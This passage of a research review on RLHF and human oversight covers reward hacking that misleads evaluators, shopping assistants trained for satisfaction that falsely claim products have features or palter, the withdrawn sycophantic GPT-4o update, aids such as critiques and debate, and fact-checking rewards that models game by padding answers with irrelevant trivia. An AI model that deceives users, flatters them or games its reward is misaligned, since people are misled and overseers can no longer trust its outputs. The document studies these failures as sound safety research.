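| Newer model and prompts only | No | Llama 3.1 | Stayed close to chance |

The bottom two rows show that the full story made a large difference. With enough information, RLHF made the answers much more accurate, even though the reward model had learned from the same public votes that Wen and colleagues used.

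The bottom row is also a problem for the critique. Chandna and colleagues write that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking in the original experiment. But when they removed the story again and kept the newer model and prompts, the reward hacking did not return. The newer model, the newer prompts, or both must therefore have contributed to the change, and they did not test the two separately.

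Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. It excludes runs in which the reward rises while accuracy stays close to chance. Yet Wen and colleagues found a very similar pattern with human evaluators, whose approval rose while the correctness of the outputs hardly changed.

Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which was near the limit of their budget. At 72% accuracy, the repaired policy still got 28% of answers wrong. They ran no human study, so they did not measure whether people would find these errors easier or harder to catch than before.

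In the programming task, the researchers found that the training code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read. The researchers did not retrain this policy, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. The programming result is the less damaged of the two because the policy saw most problems in full and the reward did depend on whether a program worked, though only on two easy tests.

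### The reply, and what is left in dispute

Wen and colleagues answered that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is weak. A person with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer either. They had not prompted or trained the policy to deceive anyone, and a flawed reward does not by itself make the resulting deception intentional. They added that common reinforcement learning software cuts off long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts as the leading laboratories can. They accepted that people may draw the line between intended and unintended deception differently.

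The reply explains the choice, but that does not make the setup standard, which is what the paper had called it. The paper itself does not explain the choice. An appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could not tell from the list whether either had received it. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier study whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, people without the full story had other help that the reward model did not, such as automatic checks of quotations.

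The critique does not affect the finding that people accepted far more of the wrong outputs after the model was trained, because the human evaluators had the passage. Whatever produced the model's arguments, evaluators with three minutes to use the passage accepted about two thirds of the wrong outputs.

The other claim is that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs, but the evidence for this is now weak for questions about a supplied text. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about documents would give it the documents, and in the only run where both the policy and the reward model had the full story, accuracy rose by 23 points.

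The original setup does, however, resemble a case where a user asks for an obscure date that neither the policy nor the reward model has learned. Both models lack the information needed to answer, just as both lacked enough of the story. The reward therefore cannot favour the right date, but it can favour a confident tone and plausible details. Wen and colleagues' results are better evidence about questions like this than about reading comprehension, although they did not test such questions.

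### A shopping assistant that had the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had the relevant facts. If a lack of information were the only problem, these models should have stayed truthful. The title borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, someone indifferent to the truth may say something true or false as it suits them.

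In the experiment, a model plays an assistant in an online shop. The customer sees three products and their prices and asks for one with a particular feature. Only the assistant can see a table of the products' features. The researchers varied whether this table listed the feature as present, absent or not specified for the cheapest product. They focused on the cheapest product because a customer would most want it to have the feature, which makes an honest "no" disappointing.

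They tested each of two models before and after training it for immediate user satisfaction, and used another language model to classify the assistant's claims. The table shows how often the assistant claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

| Feature, according to the assistant's table | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
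| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The most important result is in the bottom row, where the assistants had information that the feature was missing but, after training, usually claimed that the product had it. A test that used only products with the feature would have missed this change and found an improvement, because the top row shows that the trained assistants were more accurate than before on those products.

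Some misleading answers contained no direct falsehood. One customer insisted on a television with an OLED display, but it was not specified whether two of the three models had one. Before training, the assistant said so and offered to look at other options. After training, it replied that these two "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which suggests that they might have OLED displays without stating that they do.

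Liang and colleagues also tried to measure whether the training had damaged the model's information or only its use of it. They asked the model separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether a product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as p. They then set y to 1 if the assistant told the customer that the feature was present and to 0 if it said otherwise. Their Bullshit Index is

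1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose p is 0.9 for five products and 0.1 for another five. An assistant that claims the feature only for the first five has a correlation of 1 and an index of 0. If it claims the feature for nine of the ten, including four of the doubtful ones, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. An assistant that always claimed the opposite would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on p.

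Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models stopped reporting the information they had about the products, more than they became confused about it. This assumes that the multiple-choice probabilities reflect the models' information. If so, a probe would be more likely to work here than on Wen and colleagues' programs, because the activations should contain the correct answer, but Liang and colleagues did not test one.

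The paper also reports increases in several kinds of misleading language, as labeled by the model o3-mini. The largest increase in the shop, 57.8%, was in paltering, which means making literally true statements that mislead. After training in the shop, paltering also increased elsewhere, but much less, by 7.9% on a broader set of conversations with assistants and 4.1% on political questions. The labels are not very reliable, since when people applied them, their chance-corrected agreement was only between 0.03 and 0.18. The false claims about features are stronger evidence because they can be checked against each product's table.

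More than 80% of the trained model's answers in the shop earned the top score for satisfaction. This fits Lang and colleagues' analysis of raters who see only part of a situation. A customer who sees prices but not features has no reason to score a false "yes" lower than a true one, and may well prefer it to a disappointing "no". The experiment shows that rewarding immediate satisfaction can lead a model to give false answers even when it has the facts. It is weaker evidence about models whose developers also reward accuracy, or whose raters can look up the product.

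### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Commercial developers combine many rewards, so one that favours pleasing answers need not dominate. Such a reward seems to have gained too much influence in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

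The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

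OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests had good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, which it now says was the wrong decision.

A trial with users was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and how much people used the model. Training had already rewarded good ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. The testers' impressions were less precise, but training had not optimised the model for them.

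The incident is weaker evidence about factual errors. OpenAI published no measurements of accuracy before and after the update, and a model can encourage an impulsive decision without stating anything false. The explanation is also OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. The case does show that a developer with many rewards, tests and testers can still release a model that has learned to please its users in ways the developer did not want.

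OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track general progress than to decide whether to release a model.

### Paid raters and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. Their doubts concern training on paid raters' judgments. A developer can tell paid raters to check facts, give them sources and time, test them on questions with known answers, and drop those who do badly, but cannot do this with users who press a thumbs-up button.

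Users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may hope for a yes, while a paid rater reading the same conversation has less reason to care what the answer is. But users know what they wanted and sometimes know the subject, so, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down often points to a real fault.

Paying raters does not remove the problem, however. The comparisons that Sharma and colleagues studied came from people Anthropic had recruited to rate outputs, and these people also tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. Wen and colleagues used two question-answering rewards, one based on ratings from recruited judges and the other on ratings from visitors to Chatbot Arena. False acceptance rose by almost the same amount with both, 24.1 and 23.5 points. This is weak evidence about how the two groups differ, because neither reward model was given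 the story, so better judgments from one group could hardly have affected the result.

The timing of a rating may matter as much as who gives it. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Later ratings can reflect what happened when people acted on an answer, such as when a customer finds out whether the television has an OLED display. They don't help with errors that people never discover, which may include a wrong date in a biography.

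## Giving human raters evidence, critiques and debates

Developers have also looked for ways to help raters find errors before they judge an answer. An AI assistant can look up sources, point out possible mistakes or argue against the answer. But the assistant may be wrong too, and a rater who can't judge an answer may be no better at judging advice about it. Researchers therefore need to measure how the assistant affects raters' judgments both when it is right and when it is wrong.

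### Answers with quoted evidence

A model can help raters by showing where its answer came from. Two early systems, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), searched the web, selected passages and wrote answers that cited them. Raters saw the passages when they compared answers. A program can confirm that a quotation appears on the cited page, so the rater only has to decide whether the quotation supports the answer.

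An answer can have that support and still be false, either because the source is wrong or because the quotation leaves out something important, such as a later sentence withdrawing the claim. Training on verdicts about support could make such cases more common, because it would favour answers that are easy to find supporting pages for, and popular misconceptions have many.

### Evidence or a verdict

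Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of help make raters better at checking facts. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an assistant that checks one sentence at a time:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotations from the results.
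4. It explains what the evidence implies about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The output always has this structure, so the researchers could show different parts of it to different raters. Their 1,918 test sentences came from answers Google's Gemini had given to users. For each sentence, they used the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as the ground truth. The assistant checked each sentence 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable checks that agreed with that verdict.

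Across all the sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and the average crowdworker 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided crowdworkers was right 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either alone.

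Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant could still help people with those 280 sentences. They compared one unaided group of raters with nine groups that received different kinds of help. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters in three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
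| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus explanation and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the verdicts did best when the assistant was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This effect, called over-reliance, cancelled most of the benefit, and the overall improvement over unaided raters was not statistically significant. Quotations without a verdict helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the evidence was often useful even when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

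The interface included warnings in several places that the assistant could be misleading, and that a genuine quotation might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Raters still relied on the assistant too much, even though its confidence was shown next to its verdict and was low for all these sentences. Offering raters who were at least 80% accurate a bonus equal to the hourly wage did not prevent this either.

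Whether to show a verdict depends on how often it is right. If the accuracy rates in the table held for other sentences, showing the explanation and verdicts would work better than showing only evidence when the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Most assistants that developers would want to use are right more often than that on ordinary text, but their accuracy could fall below 74% on the outputs of a policy that has learned to exploit their mistakes.

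*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar test on 122 questions where a model's confidence was low. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted the model's wrong answer more than half the time.

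*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites the Google DeepMind result as a finding that showing evidence without a verdict avoids over-reliance. The benefit to accuracy is less certain. The study compared nine kinds of help, so one could easily appear to work by luck, and the result for quotations (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a strict correction for this. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence reduced it.

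That change also affects the study's best result, an accuracy of 91.3%, which came from combining the assistant's confident verdicts with a majority vote of raters who saw quotations. The version with unaided raters reached 89.3%, but those ratings came from the first round, and many of the assisted raters could have practised in between. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the gain. A developer might therefore do as well by giving raters more practice as by giving them an assistant.

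### Critiques that point to errors

Raters sometimes have all the information they need but do not look in the right place. Hosking's crowdworkers, for example, overlooked errors they could have found by comparing the output with the request. A critique shows raters where to look by quoting part of an answer and stating what may be wrong with it.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of computer programs. Training a critic on human ratings raises the usual problem, because a rater who can't find the error in a program can't tell whether a critique has found it. The OpenAI researchers got round this by having people plant the errors:

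1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, adds a subtle bug and writes a description of it.
2. Models write several critiques of the altered program.
3. The contractor ranks the critiques, knowing where the bug is.
4. A reward model learns from these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score highly.

To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts.

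CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors reviewing the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the programs, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know a particular software library. On ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

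However, CriticGPT also reported far more trivial or imaginary problems than people did. The two tendencies go together, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

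A larger λ gives longer critiques that miss fewer errors but contain more false alarms. The best λ depends on how well the rater can dismiss false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and a critic flags 80% of those and 20% of the sound answers. A rater who believes every alarm would reject 80 bad answers and 180 good ones.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them but seldom added new ones. The resulting critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own but were no more complete. They covered more of the serious problems than critiques by contractors working without CriticGPT.

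The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the critique had found a problem that should substantially lower the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

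The gap between 24% and 6% is only a rough measure of how much the critic helped. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and these probably contained more errors than average. The answers also had no planted bugs against which to check the reviewers' judgments, so some reviewers may have accepted a convincing but mistaken criticism. Even if every problem they confirmed was real, about three quarters of the answers the critic flagged had no serious problem that the reviewer could confirm.

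Models that critique factual text have similar weaknesses. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large language models to describe every detail in a summary that its source did not support. The best reached an F1 score of 0.67. The models often reported omissions from a summary, although their instructions were to check only what it contained. They also tended to overlook details that were true but absent from the source, presumably because these agreed with what the models had learned in training. A rater using these critiques would have to reject the complaints about omissions and could still miss an unsupported detail.

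One way to reduce over-reliance is to tell raters which answers to recheck without showing them the model's verdict. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested this on four collections of texts that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. Four language models, each with four prompts, judged 640 of the texts. Their combined verdict differed from the existing label in 182 cases. Two experts then reviewed those cases without seeing either label and found the original label wrong in 84 of them.

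The experts therefore had to read only 28% of the texts to correct 13% of the labels. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the experts agreed with them over two thirds of the time. The experts did not review texts on which the models agreed with the label, so this method cannot find errors that models and people share, including plausible falsehoods that both label as true.

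### A debate about a hidden passage

A critique gives the rater one more opinion, which may also be wrong. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, so that each can expose the other's mistakes. A less capable judge then picks the winner. They assumed that a lie is harder to defend convincingly than to refute.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Here is how a debate might go, with an invented story in which an engineer refuses to leave a space station:

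1. The judge sees the question of why she stays and two possible answers. One is that she wants to save the station's plants, which is correct, and the other is that she fears the captain.
2. Each debater writes up to 150 words for its answer without seeing what the other is writing. The first quotes "She would not let the seedlings freeze." The second quotes "Her hands shook when the captain spoke."
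3. A program compares the quotations with the story and marks both as verified. It would mark an invented quotation as unverified, and the judge has instructions not to trust those.
4. In the next round, each debater can answer the other. The first now quotes the sentence that follows the one about her hands: "It was only the cold."
5. After three rounds, the judge chooses an answer and states a level of confidence.

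The second debater's quotation was genuine but misleading. The program could not detect this, but the opponent had read the story and had a reason to find the missing sentence.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer in half the cases. They also tested judges who saw only the question and the two answers, and judges who could read the story.

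| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | about 89% or higher | 92.5% |

The accuracy figure for people who read the full story comes from annotators in an earlier study. Debate brought people without the story close to that level. They were at least 75% confident after 65% of debates, and in those cases they were right 94% of the time. Unlike typical crowdworkers, these 21 people had been picked from 30 trainees because they agreed most with others and explained their choices best, and they had weeks of practice.

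When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater defending the correct answer had picked poor quotations. After a consultancy, it was usually because the judge had failed to get the important quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In the invented story, a judge who questioned only the second debater would have to think to ask what came after the sentence about her hands.

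Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model considered most convincing. This made judges less accurate with consultants, because it strengthened arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, but more accurate with debaters. The difference matters for RLHF because a policy, like a consultant, presents one answer and learns what raters find convincing. But picking the best of up to 16 arguments is a much weaker form of optimisation than training, so the advantage of debate might not last under stronger optimisation.

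A person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). But the consultant in the table is wrong half the time, unlike most chatbots, so the table probably overstates debate's practical advantage over ordinary advice.

### When the judge can see as much as the debaters

Hiding the story from the judge gives debate an obvious way to help, because the debaters can quote text the judge cannot see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including some with no hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and four language models acted as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, but debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone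 was much less consistent.

When an article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better when it could read the article than when it relied on debate. On tasks where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and did not significantly help Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than when it answered alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Three rounds of debate gave no better results than one.

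Kenton and colleagues also made consultancy more realistic by considering only cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training it on their verdicts would reinforce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. When an opponent argued against it, judges were much better at recognising wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

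On the tasks with no hidden text, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time. So if debate lowers a judge's accuracy on right answers by one percentage point, it must raise accuracy on wrong answers by more than five points to improve overall accuracy. The two effects roughly balanced for the strongest judge, while weaker judges were less accurate overall with debate. A developer might accept this lower accuracy if the alternative is to reward confident errors.

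All the judges in that study were models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text to quote from. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The researchers made sure about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is more likely to accept a false statement about how the United States regulated them.

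Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if people had merely guessed again, because the group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 people, the margin of error on the final figure runs from about 47% to 68%, so accuracy after debate was not clearly better than guessing or than accuracy after consultancy.

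Combining several people's verdicts gave better results. A majority vote among people who had read the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Letting groups discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after. Among model judges with no planted beliefs, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant.

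One of the nine kinds of help that Jain and colleagues tested was a short debate. Raters saw two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters. The debate did not make raters over-rely on the assistant, but it also didn't help them when the assistant was right. The researchers suspect that many raters ignored the debate, since it was twice as long as any other aid. They also had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

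People therefore gained most from debate when the debaters had a text the judge lacked and the judge could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that debates will need such verifiable evidence to be useful, because a debater could otherwise invent a whole alternative story. For factual claims, debaters could cite reference sources, as they did in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), but the judge would still have to decide which sources to believe.

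### Choosing an aid

The best aid depends on why raters make mistakes. If they lack a fact, such as an obscure date of birth, they need a source. Two debaters who don't know the date can only argue about guesses, and a critic can at most warn that nobody has checked it. If raters have the source but read it too quickly, a critique can direct them to the right sentence with little extra effort. A debate is most useful when a misleading argument is easy to make and the evidence against it is hard for the rater to find.

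The studies give some idea of the effort involved, though a sentence, a program and a story are not comparable units of work.

| Aid | Human time | Text the models generated |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations from a search | About 4 minutes per sentence | 50 fact-checks per sentence |
| Critique of a program | About 50 minutes per review by a contractor | 28 critiques per program |
| Debate or consultancy about a story | At least 9 minutes per verdict | Up to 96 draft arguments per debate |

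The times for quotations and debates are averages calculated from each study's totals. Much of the generated text was used to choose the best version or estimate confidence, so a developer could save money by generating less text, with some loss of quality. Human time is harder to save because a debate of up to 900 words takes several minutes to read. Paying for three ordinary verdicts instead may be a better use of the money if raters make different mistakes.

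Better verdicts should lead to better models, but few researchers have tested whether they do. McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to train one model with critique-assisted ratings and another without, and they warn that a critic could add its own consistent biases. Carro and colleagues cite recent experiments that trained models through debate. One produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Another improved mathematical accuracy with a weaker model as the judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit that judge.

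## Fact-checking as a reward

Jain and colleagues built their assistant to help raters, but a program that splits a text into claims and looks each one up can also work without a rater. Researchers first used such programs to measure models' accuracy and later to train models. Unlike a model judge without search, these programs compare an answer with documents.

The procedure is much like the assistant's. The program splits an answer into individual claims, rewords them so each makes sense alone, searches for evidence and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. A formula then turns the labels into a single number, which is the reward.

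A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing about it. Even if every label is right, the policy learns whatever the reward formula scores highly.

### An answer with five claims

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a model replies: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and died in 1936." The checker extracts five claims: her place of birth, her year of birth, the two prizes and her year of death. The first four are true, but she died in 1934.

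Let T be the number of claims and S the number that the evidence supports. Precision is S/T, which is 0.8 here. The table compares this answer with four other versions, assuming the checker makes no mistakes. F1@5 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is S/5, capped at 1, so five supported claims count as a full answer. The last column is the main part of a reward that researchers proposed in 2025.

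| Version of the answer | S | T | Precision | F1@5 | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Only her place of birth | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Original without the year of death | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Original plus five true claims about Warsaw | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Original plus ten guesses about her schooldays, half of them right | 9 | 15 | 0.60 | 1.00 recall, 0.75 F1 | 0.56 |

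Precision gives full marks to the answer that mentions only Warsaw. A policy that is slightly unsure of every other claim would score highest by leaving them all out. Counting supported claims has the opposite effect. The last two answers tie for first with nine each, although one contains a single error and the other six.

The two combined formulas avoid both extremes and give the guesses a low score. But they still give a higher score to the answer that gets the year of death wrong and is padded with facts about Warsaw than to the shorter answer with no errors. Padding raises the score even under precision alone, because safe claims make a false one a smaller share of the total. None of these formulas measures whether a claim answers the question.

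### From measurement to training

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how claim-level checking developed. FActScore, a metric from 2023, checked biographies claim by claim. In 2024, SAFE extended the method to other subjects by searching Google, and it included a step that removed irrelevant claims. VeriScore's developers objected that this step also removed many claims worth checking. Their metric, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, but it credits supported claims even when they are off the subject.

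The first training methods ran these checks in advance. FLAME, from 2024, had a model write several answers to each factual question, ranked them by precision, and used the ranking for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Before that step, FLAME trained the model on example answers, using the model's own instead of human ones for factual questions. Human answers may contain facts the model has never learned, and imitating them could teach it to make claims it has no basis for.

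Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer the policy writes, which makes checking harder. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that the existing checkers were too slow for this, and that a policy could raise its precision by giving less detail. Its reward adds three terms:

S/(1 + T) + a · log(1 + S) + b · (relevance).

The second term rewards detail, and the third depends on whether a model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer. The weights a and b set how much these terms count. An answer whose reasoning is not in the required format gets −1 instead. In the published results, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies and from 60.2% to 79.7% on a broader set of factual requests. On the broader set, the number of supported claims per answer also rose, from 30.7 to 36.9.

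Other researchers have tried to avoid searching during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist for each question of facts that the base model can already state correctly. The policy earns reward for covering the checklist, while a reward model estimates whether its claims are true. This takes far fewer resources than searching, but the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, as it can with any learned reward.

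*Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two others that use retrieved evidence. One combines VeriScore with terms for detail and relevance to discourage very short answers. The other uses a binary reward. If an answer earns this reward only when none of its claims fails, longer answers are less likely to earn it. For example, if each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, while an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance.

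### Five methods under the same conditions

The developers of these methods tested them on different base models and questions, often with different judges, so their results are hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues therefore retrained five methods, first in conditions close to the original ones and then on a single base model:

- FLAME uses DPO on answers ranked by precision.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average.
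- KnowRL uses reinforcement learning on short questions, with a reward for declining to answer.
- FactGRPO is the researchers' name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.
- FAITH estimates from repeated answers whether the model knows something, puts the estimate in the prompt, and rewards answers and refusals that fit it.

None of the original results replicated in full. FLAME produced more accurate biographies than standard training, but by 2.6 points rather than the published 5.6. Most of that advantage came from a smaller drop in accuracy during DPO. Ordinary DPO lowered the FActScore from 53.9 to 51.6, while FLAME's version lowered it from 54.6 to 54.2. FLAME also claimed that its method did not reduce helpfulness, but a judge preferred its answers to the standard model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with a published 51.2%. The original reward models were not available,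 and the substitutes may explain part of this gap.

FactAlign's released model beat its base model by 2.7 points on F1@100. When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model without some of the original data, the score fell by 2.6 points. The original paper also reported a small drop without those data, so the gain may depend more on the data than on the reward.

For the direct comparison, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method. GPT-4o graded short answers against reference answers, and VeriScore checked longer ones against web search results. SimpleQA, in the table, is a set of difficult short-answer questions.

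| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Claims per biography | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

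"Untrained" here means without any of the five methods. No method made the model substantially more factual. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO had one statistically significant gain, of 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. The gain was no longer significant when they raised the number of claims that counts as a full answer from 20 to 23.

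The rewards did not cause the large losses on TruthfulQA. After learning from examples but before training on the reward, FactGRPO already scored 23.6% and FAITH 16.5%. The reward step changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points for any method. FAITH had learned from very short reference answers, which explains its three-word biographies better than the reward does.

The comparison shows that these methods did little in short training runs on one small model. The FactGRPO run had 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Each method was run only once, so the researchers could not measure how much results vary by chance. FactGRPO's published gains might still appear with full training.

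### What the rewards paid for

The length of training matters less for the researchers' analysis of the reward formulas. One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The checker found support for nearly all of this, and the answer scored 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the factuality term. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

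Both answers came from a run without the relevance term, but that term would have made little difference. It adds at most 0.1 when a judge prefers the answer to the reference, and subtracts nothing when the answer is off topic. In both answers the model admitted it did not know, but it earned its reward by adding trivia.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their figures show that the reward gives credit for irrelevant facts, but not that training made the model add more of them. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant supported claims, at the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers. Subtraction from the researchers' averages gives about 1.1 such claims per biography for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained model. The reward also stayed almost flat over the 400 steps, so the policy had hardly begun to optimise it. A longer run would better test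 whether the policy learns to pad.

Other rewards depended on format or length:

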